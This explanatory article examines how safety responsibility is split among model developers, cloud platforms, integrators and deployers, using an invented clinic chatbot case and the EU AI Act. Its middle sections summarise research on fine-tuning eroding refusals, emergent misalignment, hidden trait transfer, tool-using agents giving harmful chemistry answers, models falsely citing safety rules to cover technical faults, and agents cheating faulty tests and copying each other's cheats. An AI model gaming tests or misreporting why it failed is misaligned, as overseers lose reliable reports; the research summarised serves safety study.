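# Who is responsible for AI safety when many companies build one system

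## The layers of an AI supply chain and what each company can see

An AI supply chain is the network of organizations that contribute to an AI product and bring it into use. Few companies make such a product alone. One company trains the underlying model, another runs it on its computers, and another builds an application around it. The organization that the public deals with may have done none of this work. If the product hurts someone, each company can point to something it did not control and something it did not know. How to divide responsibility for safety among them is unsettled in law and policy, and depends a good deal on what each company can see.

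Four roles recur in AI supply chains. The model developer trains an AI model and decides how to release it. The cloud platform owns the computers that run the model, and customers often reach the model through it. The integrator builds an application on someone else's model by adding instructions, data, tools or further training. The deployer uses the finished application in its own work or offers it to the public. Companies nearer the model's origin are called upstream, and those nearer the people affected are called downstream. Some companies fill several roles. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, sell access to both their own models and other developers' models. The full chain also includes chip makers and the workers who label training data, who are upstream of the model developer.

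### A clinic's appointment assistant

An invented case shows how the roles fit together. Patients of a medical clinic can book and move appointments through an assistant on its website. A small software firm built the assistant and sells it to several hundred clinics. The firm has no model of its own, so it pays a cloud platform for access to a general-purpose model, which can serve many uses, most of which its developer did not choose. One evening a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin moves her appointment and then asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. The assistant replies that the usual dose is fine. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the patient ends up in hospital.

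The model developer chose the training data, decided which requests the model should decline and tested it before release. One test may have covered a safety property, which is a checkable statement about the model's behavior, such as "does not give dosage advice". The developer's staff know the result of that test, but they do not know that the clinic exists and have never read the software firm's instructions. They also do not see the conversation, because the model runs on the cloud platform's machines.

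The cloud platform decides which models and versions to offer, which filters customers can add and on what terms, and it can cut a customer off. It knows that the software firm is a customer and how heavily the firm uses it, but not that the requests come from patients. This gap is realistic, since *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) reports that AI services typically run few if any checks on who their customers are or what they intend, use standard contracts for at least their smaller customers, and bill by the request.

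The software firm, as integrator, wrote the instructions that accompany every patient's message. It directed the model to handle bookings and to answer other questions in a friendly way, because early customers had complained about an assistant that refused too much. The firm never added a simple filter that could block most questions about medicines, because it thinks of its product as a calendar tool. It has not seen the developer's training data or detailed test results, so it cannot tell how reliably the model declines medical questions. If it has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples), it may have weakened the developer's safeguards without noticing.

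The clinic, as deployer, switched the assistant on, left it running at night and assigned nobody to read the conversations. It holds the patient's record, so it is the only company that knows about the warfarin. It has never seen the instructions and may not know whose model is answering its patients. No company in this chain both knew about the prescription and influenced how the model replies.

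### Many hands and the accountability horizon

The "problem of many hands" is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome that many people helped to produce. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, pointing out that teams write software using components that other teams wrote. Cobbe and colleagues build on her account and argue that cloud services have changed the problem. A software vendor in the 1990s put components together and shipped a finished product. Today each company keeps running its own part and sells access to it, and the product exists only while data flows between them. The patient's question travels from the clinic's website to the software firm's servers and on to the cloud platform, and the reply returns the same way.

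An upstream company keeps its control after the sale, since it can alter or withdraw a service on which its customers' products depend. Data can take a different path from one use to the next, so the full list of companies involved may become clear only afterwards. A flaw in one service passes to every application that relies on it, and a customer who notices odd behavior may struggle to find the source. The cloud platform also has more bargaining power than the software firm. It has so many customers that it barely depends on the firm, while the firm could not operate without the platform, so the firm accepts take-it-or-leave-it terms that disclaim liability.

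Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see along the supply chain its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but beyond that it may know nothing and have no way to find out. Cobbe and colleagues argue against relying on risk assessment for this reason. Assessing the risks of an AI product requires knowing how the technology was made and where and for what people use it. Model developers and platforms know about production, while deployers know about use, and neither group can see what the other knows. In many cases, therefore, no company knows enough about both, or controls enough of both, to assess the risks reliably or reduce them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest partial remedies, such as tracking data flows or "know your customer" checks like those in banking, but they expect such checks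 to extend a provider's view by only one or two steps.

This argument is based on how such services work, without measurements of how much each company can see. Companies could also see more if they chose to. The software firm could tell the platform in one sentence what it is building, and the platform could ask. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) separates three reasons why a user may be unaware of a risk from upstream: a supplier knows of the risk and keeps it confidential, the supplier does not know that it has created one, or the risk comes from the way several suppliers' technologies interact and shows up only in use. A duty to disclose would deal with risks kept confidential but would do little about a risk that nobody has yet noticed. In the clinic's case, the developer's model may decline dosage questions in every test, and the instruction to be friendly and answer questions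 may be harmless with another model. The bad advice comes from the combination, so someone has to test the assembled product to find it.

The same work proposes to keep the regulated user primarily responsible while giving upstream companies a share according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria can point to different companies. The clinic knows the patient, the software firm can prevent the harm most easily, and the developer made a model that tends to answer such questions at all. Without an agreed order of priority, each company can cite the criterion that favors it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which companies plausibly pass blame along the chain and poor record-keeping makes it hard to find either the point of failure or the party able to repair it. *No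 One to Blame* (2026) also lists gaps between organizations among the conditions under which accountability for AI fails, along with others, such as opaque systems, that would be a problem even for a company working alone.

### Three things that responsibility can mean

People arguing about AI supply chains often switch between three meanings of "responsibility", and a proposal that makes sense under one meaning can fail under another.

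A duty to prevent harm requires a company to act before anything goes wrong, for example by training the model differently, adding a filter, or having a nurse read the overnight conversations. Such a duty is useful only where the company can change something that affects the risk of harm. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, recommends assigning these responsibilities to particular roles during development, because the people involved will include data suppliers, engineers, project managers and operators, often from different organizations.

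A duty to pass on information requires a company to tell others what they need to know, as the EU AI Act requires of developers of general-purpose models. The duty can apply both up and down the supply chain. The developer might have to tell the software firm how often its model gives dosage advice, and the clinic might have to report the patient's injury to the software firm and the developer. A company can have this duty even if it can't prevent the harm itself.

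Liability determines who pays after harm occurs. A court or legislature may place it on a company that could not have prevented the harm, for instance because the injured person dealt only with that company. The patient knows the clinic's name but has probably never heard of the software firm.

A law can give each of these responsibilities to a different company, for example by making the clinic compensate the patient, the software firm block questions about medicines, and the developer publish its test results. Problems arise when one duty depends on another that the law doesn't impose. If the clinic is liable but has no right to information, it bears a risk it can't judge or sensibly insure. If the developer must publish test results but nobody downstream has a duty to act on them, publishing them may change nothing.

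### How the chain looks from outside

Assigning responsibility along a supply chain depends partly on being able to trace the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to do this from public documents. For each of 36 large model providers, and for each month since November 2022, a program searched Google for the company's name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". The program saved the pages it could open, and a language model read each page twice and recorded every relationship between two organizations, with its type, its direction and the supporting passage. The resulting dataset covers over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organizations. Most of the analysis uses the 4,520 organizations that appeared at least three times and the roughly 37,000 ties among them. Tracing a path through this network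 takes seconds. One path leads from OpenAI to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which has used OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft's cloud platform.

The network is concentrated. Among 3,677 companies with established ties to other companies, the best-connected tenth accounted for 80 percent of tie strength. Cen and colleagues also computed the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

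HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one company's share of all the ties. The HHI for the whole network was 0.020, which means two ties picked at random involve the same company about 2 percent of the time. That is around 72 times as often as if every company had the same number of ties. The inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same value. It was 51 for the whole network, about 28 for ties involving models and about 18 for chips and computing. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most ties.

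These figures count documented relationships, so a tie worth billions counts the same as a small one. The search design also pushes the result toward concentration. Every query named one of the 36 starting companies, and the fifteen best-connected companies in the main ranking were all among those 36. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this skew. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but the evidence is mixed. The top tenth's share has trended upward, but so has 1/HHI, which is higher when the spread is more even. The individual records look sound. In a check of 50 random ties, 45 were right in every field, one had a wrong status, and the sources of the other four could no longer be checked. The check doesn't measure how many ties the program missed. The program read mainly English-language pages outside paywalls, and four-fifths of the ties each appear in only one document.

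The map also has the least detail where harm tends to occur. The clinic and its software firm would not issue a press release about their contract, and the main analysis leaves out organizations with only one or two mentions. The map is more informative about the developers and platforms at the top of the chain, which are furthest from the clinic's patients. This information bears directly on how to divide responsibility, because if a few of these companies stand behind thousands of products, a safeguard or defect that one of them introduces will reach a great many people.

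### What engineers regard as their job

A company's position in the chain also shapes what its employees think they should look at. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems about how they dealt with the harms their systems might cause. The participants worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, from small startups to firms with more than 100,000 workers, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors.

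The participants readily acknowledged that AI systems can do harm, but they almost always assigned the job of dealing with it to someone else in the chain. A researcher who had developed a general method for optimizing models could name no concerns specific to his work, only ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another participant at that end of the chain compared himself to a distant supplier of the arms trade. He said "I make a piece of equipment that makes pipe", and someone else had turned the pipe into gun barrels. Further down, an engineer who built machine translation demos from existing components did not take full responsibility for the components, because others had written them. He did not take it for biased translations either, because the client who deployed the service would have "the final responsibility".

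The person closest to the user was a technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defense customers. He saw more of the possible harms, and his company screened its buyers. But he was glad that program managers stood between him and the users, and he wanted to attend fewer customer meetings. He was also uneasy that his product depended upstream on Facebook's Oculus headsets, because he did not trust Facebook.

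Widder and Nafus trace this outlook to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but engineers also learn from it to treat what happens beyond their own part as properly someone else's concern. This complicates Cobbe and colleagues' idea of an accountability horizon, which describes companies that cannot see beyond it, because some of these engineers could have seen more and preferred not to. If that is common, a duty to pass on information will achieve little unless the recipient also has a duty to act on it.

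The study has clear limits. Widder and Nafus found participants partly through their own contacts and referrals, and all but one were men. They published the first version in September 2022, before ChatGPT, when an application was more often a patchwork of small components than a layer on top of one general-purpose model. Interviews also show how engineers describe their work, which may differ from what their employers' contracts require. Widder's later summary, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (2023), sets out three possible ways forward. Companies could keep the modular structure and state plainly who does which ethical task, or they could build stronger connections between the people who make a component and those who use it. A more radical option is to look for ways to solve problems without modular chains.

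### What model developers disclose about use

Model developers have the widest reach, and since 2023 researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have tracked what they make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 36 of which concern what happens downstream. The researchers used reports submitted by seven of the companies and collected public information on the other six themselves. Two researchers scored each item independently, and every company could contest its result.

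The average score was about 41 out of 100, against 58 a year earlier. That fall overstates the change in companies' conduct, because 55 of the indicators were new and many of the old ones had become stricter. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report did fall, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent, according to the summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

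Developers are fairly open about the rules they set for others. All 13 state which uses they permit and prohibit, and they averaged 75 percent on measures to reduce risk downstream, including guidance for companies that build on the model. They disclose far less about how their models are used, averaging 25 percent on usage data and 29 percent on impact, a category that covers which products use the model and who the users are. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Anthropic went furthest in describing what people do with a model, with an analysis of a million consumer conversations, so a developer that runs its own service can learn a good deal about use.

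IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored well on both usage data and impact, but both said they lack information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what purposes. Under the scoring rules, a developer can earn a point by saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that has it, so some transparency points may reflect admitted gaps in what the developer knows. For the other companies, the Index cannot distinguish between information a developer lacks and information it has not published, because it measures public disclosure. A developer may also tell large customers more under contract.

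Downstream companies also have limited information about the models they use. Only four of the 13 developers evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results when it came out. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into the model, but only three published evidence of how well these worked. A software firm like the one in the clinic's chain could therefore learn from most developers' public documents that safeguards exist, but rarely whether it can rely on them. The model may also change after the firm starts using it. All 13 companies publish a log of changes, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so a firm that builds on their models may have trouble confirming that it is still using the version it tested.

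## How a model's safety behavior changes as others build on it

Even a firm that knows which version of a model it is using cannot treat the developer's test results as results for its own product. A safety test measures how one version of a model responds to one set of requests under one set of instructions, often with no documents or tools attached. Integrators routinely change most of these conditions. Safety engineers regard safety as a property of a whole system because a sound part can contribute to a dangerous machine when someone combines it with other parts or uses it in a setting its maker never considered. Experiments since 2023 show that such changes can greatly alter an AI model's safety behavior, even when nobody is trying to weaken it.

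### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Early evidence came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories prohibited by OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, gave them to two models before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. After one pass through Alpaca, one of the datasets they used and a common collection of everyday instructions and helpful answers, the share of answers given the most harmful grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Meta's Llama-2. Mixing examples of safe behavior into the data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to about 20 percent. Qi and colleagues suggested that the new training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with caution.

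Those models are long outdated, but small recent ones show the same weakness. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on up to five kinds of harmless data. In 15 of 16 combinations, the model refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. The size of the drop was hard to predict from the kind of data. Mathematics data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while programming data lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another.

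Two of the study's examples resemble real products. Fine-tuning a clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors cut its refusals on a standard test from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. Its score on medical exam questions barely moved, so a firm that checked only medical competence would have noticed little. A loan assistant lost 4 points on a general refusal test after fine-tuning, but it no longer refused any improper requests about fair lending. In 96 percent of its responses to those requests, it cited traits such as sex or religion. Much of that problem predated the fine-tuning, since the original model refused only 8 percent of the lending requests and cited such traits in 67 percent of its responses. Each result comes from a single training run. Lexsi Labs, the company behind the study, sells commercial licenses for the repair software that the study presents.

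The measured safety of a medical model depends heavily on how it was fine-tuned and how it is tested. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that unsafe responses rose from 1.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 61.2 percent for a medical version called UltraMedical, but only to 4.8 percent for another medical version. In contrast, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical fine-tuning consistently improved safety, while three other medical model families became less safe. Different test questions could explain the conflict. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of test and grader, and that automated graders are unreliable when a fine-tuned model gives incoherent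 answers.

Medical safety also involves more than refusals. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B reversed 14 of the 28 judgments it had initially got right once the account it received contained contradictions. An integrator therefore needs a test that resembles how it will use the model.

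Seth and colleagues argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage. That is clearly true of a downloaded model, whose developer may never learn that the new version exists. But when customers fine-tune through a developer's own service, the developer runs the training and could test every resulting model, as Qi and colleagues suggested. They also asked who is liable if a customer removes a safeguard by accident. They wrote that fine-tuning might break the causal link to the original developer, and that it was unclear whether anyone would be liable under existing law.

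### Narrow training that changes behavior elsewhere

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one task can also make it misbehave on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after similar training.

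Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. Their models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal test alone could have missed the change. Few firms would train a model on sabotaged code, but other researchers produced similar effects with bad medical, legal and financial advice, which could enter a company's data by mistake. Most of these datasets were at least partly artificial, so it is unclear how often ordinary company records would have the same effect.

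The effect also varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception and discrimination, on topics outside the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room that the model had to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

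Here r is the rate of misbehavior before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20 to 60 percent gives a Δ of 0.5. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, which suggests that the bad answers caused the rise in misbehavior.

The two newest models were the least affected, but Qwen's result may partly reflect its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method changed only some of its parts. The results also cast doubt on the usual test. On average, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that earlier researchers relied on, although their discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the new scale.

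### New instructions

An integrator can change a model's behavior without any training, by rewriting the standing instructions that accompany each request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of instructions and compared their refusals of the same requests. They wanted to know whether instructions help a model tell dangerous requests from safe ones, or merely make it refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two:

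d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

Instructions had a much larger effect on c than on d′. On average, c was 0.553 when the instructions favored direct answers and 0.302 when they favored refusal, and it fell in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about typical in these tests, this drop in c would raise refusals of dangerous requests from about 74 to 82 percent and refusals of safe ones from 4 to 7 percent. An integrator that asks for friendlier answers, like the clinic's software firm, can expect fewer refusals of both kinds. There is less evidence for the three leading commercial models, which each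 answered only 28 to 30 of the requests.

More safety wording can also make faults harder to find. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) found that all four models it tested more often cited safety or privacy rules that did not apply after such wording was added to their instructions. In some cases, the real reason the model could not complete the task was a technical failure. A deployer that believes such an excuse has no reason to report the fault, such as a broken database connection, to the integrator.

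### Added data

Many products search a collection of documents and give the model relevant extracts along with the user's question. This helps the model answer accurately, but it can also supply a dangerous answer that the model would otherwise lack or decline to give. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 346 harmful questions, varying the Wikipedia articles supplied with them. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer 6.4 percent of the time without any article and 41.3 percent of the time when one of the articles contained the answer. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate rose from 15.9 to 82.9 percent.

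Articles on the same topic that lacked the answer had mixed effects, and unrelated articles made the models safer. Qwen ranked third of the five models for safety without documents but last with relevant ones, so a buyer who compared the models only without documents would have misjudged it. Phi-4 was the safest in both cases. An earlier study, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), found that even harmless documents could make a model less safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3 percent of the time without documents and 7.9 percent with documents that an automated filter had rated safe. Such filters are less accurate on documents than on answers, so some of the documents may have been harmful. The integrator or deployer chooses the document collection, and the model developer usually never sees it.

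### Connected tools

Tools let a model take actions such as searching a database, sending a message or canceling a booking. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models given the same prompts broke no rules when they could only write text, but broke them in up to 85 percent of cases when they had tools.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested recent OpenAI models inside five AI agents built for scientific work. They kept each model the same and added the agent's software, which gives the model instructions and tools and calls it repeatedly. They used 50 plainly worded harmful chemistry requests and counted a request as a failure if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. GPT-5.2 failed on 2 percent of the requests by itself, 20 percent inside ChemToolAgent, 24 percent inside Biomni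 and 72 percent inside DrugAgent. A fourth agent, STELLA, caused no increase. Lee and colleagues do not yet know which parts of the software made the difference, so an integrator can't simply leave those parts out.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training alone cannot make a model's actions safe, because safety depends on what authority someone has granted, and the model's inputs do not contain that information. For example, canceling an appointment is fine if the patient asked for it and wrong if a stranger did. The paper slightly overstates this, since an integrator can describe permissions in the model's instructions. But a booking system that rejects cancellations from anyone who has not logged in will work even if the model misreads those instructions, and the model developer cannot build that check for every customer.

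An AI system can behave differently in a new setting even when its model and tools stay the same. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a vending machine for the model developer Anthropic. After improvements, it did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

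### Compression and silent updates

Compression makes a model cheaper to run. One method stores the model's internal numbers less precisely, and another, called distillation, trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Both produce a new model that the original safety tests did not cover. A cloud platform could compress an open-weight model, and its customers might notice only that replies are faster.

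Distillation can also pass on faults that inspecting the training data would not reveal. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, deleted any with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned.

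In a silent update, the developer or platform replaces the model behind a service while the integrator's own software stays the same. In the chemistry experiment, DrugAgent raised the failure rate by 70 percentage points with GPT-5.2, 46 with GPT-5.5, 18 with GPT-5.6-Luna and none with GPT-6-Luna. Moving to a newer model would have helped here, but testing only the newest one would not have shown an integrator how the others behaved. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or surrounding software change. To do that, an integrator has to know about the change, and only the developer or platform can reliably report it.

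### Several AI agents working together

Companies increasingly have AI agents share work with one another, which can spread bad behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 AI agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code always failed. They could submit honest code or report the fault, but they were told not to write code that merely produced the answer the faulty test expected.

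Seven percent of the AI agents cheated in this way when working alone. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any colleague's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who were not given it. The model developer could hardly have tested for this, because whoever sets up the team chooses the wording.

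Of the AI agents that saw another agent's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. A warning from an honest agent worked well only if it came before the system accepted the cheat. With a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when it was already marked as accepted.

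In networks of 256 AI agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others, but none cheated on the next problem. The evidence is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, ran most of them on a single model and used only programming problems with a faulty test. The results also depended heavily on the choice of model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The developer's training and the integrator's setup therefore both affect whether agents cheat, and testing one AI agent at a time would miss their combined effect.

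### What a filter adds

Integrators often put a filter between the model and the user to catch failures. Suppose that users make 10,000 dangerous requests and the model answers 2 percent of them. The number of dangerous answers that reach users is

N × p × (1 − s)

where N is the number of dangerous requests, p is the share that the model answers and s is the share of those answers that the filter stops. The figures below are invented.

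| Situation | Dangerous answers from the model | Share the filter stops | Answers that reach users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model, filter with different weaknesses | 200 | 95% | 10 |
| Original model, filter with the same blind spots | 200 | 40% | 120 |
| Fine-tuned model that answers 10%, first filter | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |

The second filter may look just as good as the first in its maker's tests. But it might stop 95 percent of dangerous answers in general and only 40 percent of this model's, because the filter and the model miss the same unusual wording. Someone has to test the two together, because using the same model for both jobs does not prove that they share blind spots. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment ran on the same model as the AI agents it checked and still caught nearly every cheat.

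Different companies are best placed to find each number in the calculation. The developer can measure the 2 percent before release, and the filter's maker can measure the 95 percent on its own examples. Finding the 40 percent requires running both products together, which is normally the integrator's job. The integrator can also measure the rise to 10 percent after fine-tuning, as can the developer if the training runs on its service. The number of dangerous requests can be found only in records of actual use, which the deployer, integrator or platform may hold, if anyone keeps them. Testing has to follow fine-tuning because, as the third row shows, five times as many dangerous answers get through even though the filter works as well as before.

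NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government policy document, calls for developers and deployers to share information with each other so that they can adjust their systems.

### How carmakers handle a part built before its use is known

Carmakers have a procedure for a similar problem. A chip maker may design a brake controller without knowing which cars will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier first writes down its assumptions about what the part will do, which safety requirements it must meet and what the rest of the vehicle will provide. It might assume that a separate circuit will put the brakes into a safe state within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding. It then designs and tests the chip against these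 assumptions and gives customers a list of them.

The carmaker or its brake supplier must check each of the chip maker's assumptions against the actual vehicle, because the chip maker's test results apply only where those assumptions hold. If the circuit takes 50 milliseconds, longer than the chip maker assumed, the company can replace the circuit, show that the slower response is still safe, or ask for a different chip. The chip maker must therefore explain what it tested, and the company that can see the whole vehicle must act on that information.

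*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a notice for open-weight models stating that the safety results apply only to one specific release and do not automatically carry over to modified versions. Under the notice, anyone who fine-tunes the model would be expected to publish new results.

Several parts of the full method would fail for a general-purpose model. The chip maker knows it is making a brake controller, but the model developer can't list every use its customers will invent. The developer could write "not for medical questions" in its assumptions, but the clinic can't guarantee what patients will type. No one knows all the conditions that matter, either. Before Vaid's experiments, a developer would have had little reason to warn customers against a sentence about how a team accepts its work.

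The car industry's method also relies on the part staying unchanged after the supplier delivers it. A carmaker does not retrain its brake controller, and the chip maker does not replace it overnight. Carmakers also employ engineers who can check a supplier's assumptions, and they have enough buying power to demand missing information. A small software firm that uses a cloud platform on standard terms may have neither.

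A narrower version could still work. The developer could state the exact model version it tested, the languages it used, and whether the test included fine-tuning, documents, tools or other AI agents. The software firm could compare that list with its own product in a few minutes and see from the differences what to test again.

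## The EU AI Act's division of duties

The EU AI Act will make some exchanges of this kind compulsory. It holds one company responsible for each high-risk AI system and requires that company's suppliers to help it. A system is high-risk if it has a sensitive use that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The rules for these systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. EU legislators settled the current wording in July 2026, when they amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

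### The Act's roles

The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In most supply chains that company is the integrator. Importers and distributors, which bring in or resell systems, have lighter duties. A company that trains a general-purpose model is also a provider, but of a model rather than a system, and a separate chapter covers its duties. The Act has no special role for cloud platforms. A platform is a provider if it sells its own finished system, and one of the integrator's suppliers if it passes on another company's model.

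The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. Before selling the system, it must assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and secure enough. It must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements and which providers can often carry out themselves. After the sale, it must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

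The duty to prevent harm falls mainly on the company that decides what the system is for. That company may never have seen the model's training data or detailed test results. Article 25, titled "Responsibilities along the AI value chain", addresses this problem by specifying who becomes the provider when another company changes or rebrands a system, and what other companies must give the provider.

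### Three ways to become a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else built if it rebrands the system, modifies it or changes its purpose. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on a European Commission website, marks the July 2026 changes to the text.

Rebranding means putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. The two companies may divide the obligations differently by contract, so a large buyer could try to leave the obligations with a small vendor, as buyers have done with duties under European due diligence laws.

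A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. A change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, adds performance reviews and attendance records to its inputs, and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. These changes would probably make the retailer the provider. The retailer's status is less clear if it only retrains the system on recent applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's menu. A lower cut-off can change who gets an interview, even though the code and the training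 data stay the same.

Schnurr wrote this paper and a companion paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank with corporate members. Several members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input, but the views are Schnurr's own. These companies supply services that other firms build into AI products, so they have an interest in how regulators interpret Article 25.

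The third way a company can become the provider is by giving a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one. This applies even if the company makes no technical changes. For example, a firm that licenses a general-purpose assistant and uses it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a recruitment system and takes on all of a provider's duties.

A separate rule covers physical products. If a medical device maker sells a device with an AI safety component under its own name, the maker is the provider of that component, even if a software company wrote it.

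Later modifications are judged against the original conformity assessment, so a provider can avoid a new assessment by describing many possible changes at the outset. In Schnurr's example, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model behind its recruitment system with a newer version, and the change significantly affects accuracy. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated. However, a provider can anticipate a replacement without knowing its effects, which varied widely between models in the chemistry tests by Lee and colleagues.

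### What the first provider must hand over

When a company becomes the provider in one of these three ways, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate with its successor. The amended article lists three things that this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies with the Act,
- information about known limitations and failure modes,
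- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The right to test matters most for faults that appear only in a new combination, because the first provider cannot describe them. But the article does not define "targeted" access, so the companies could disagree about whether a few hundred test requests are enough or whether the new provider also needs to inspect the system's internal settings.

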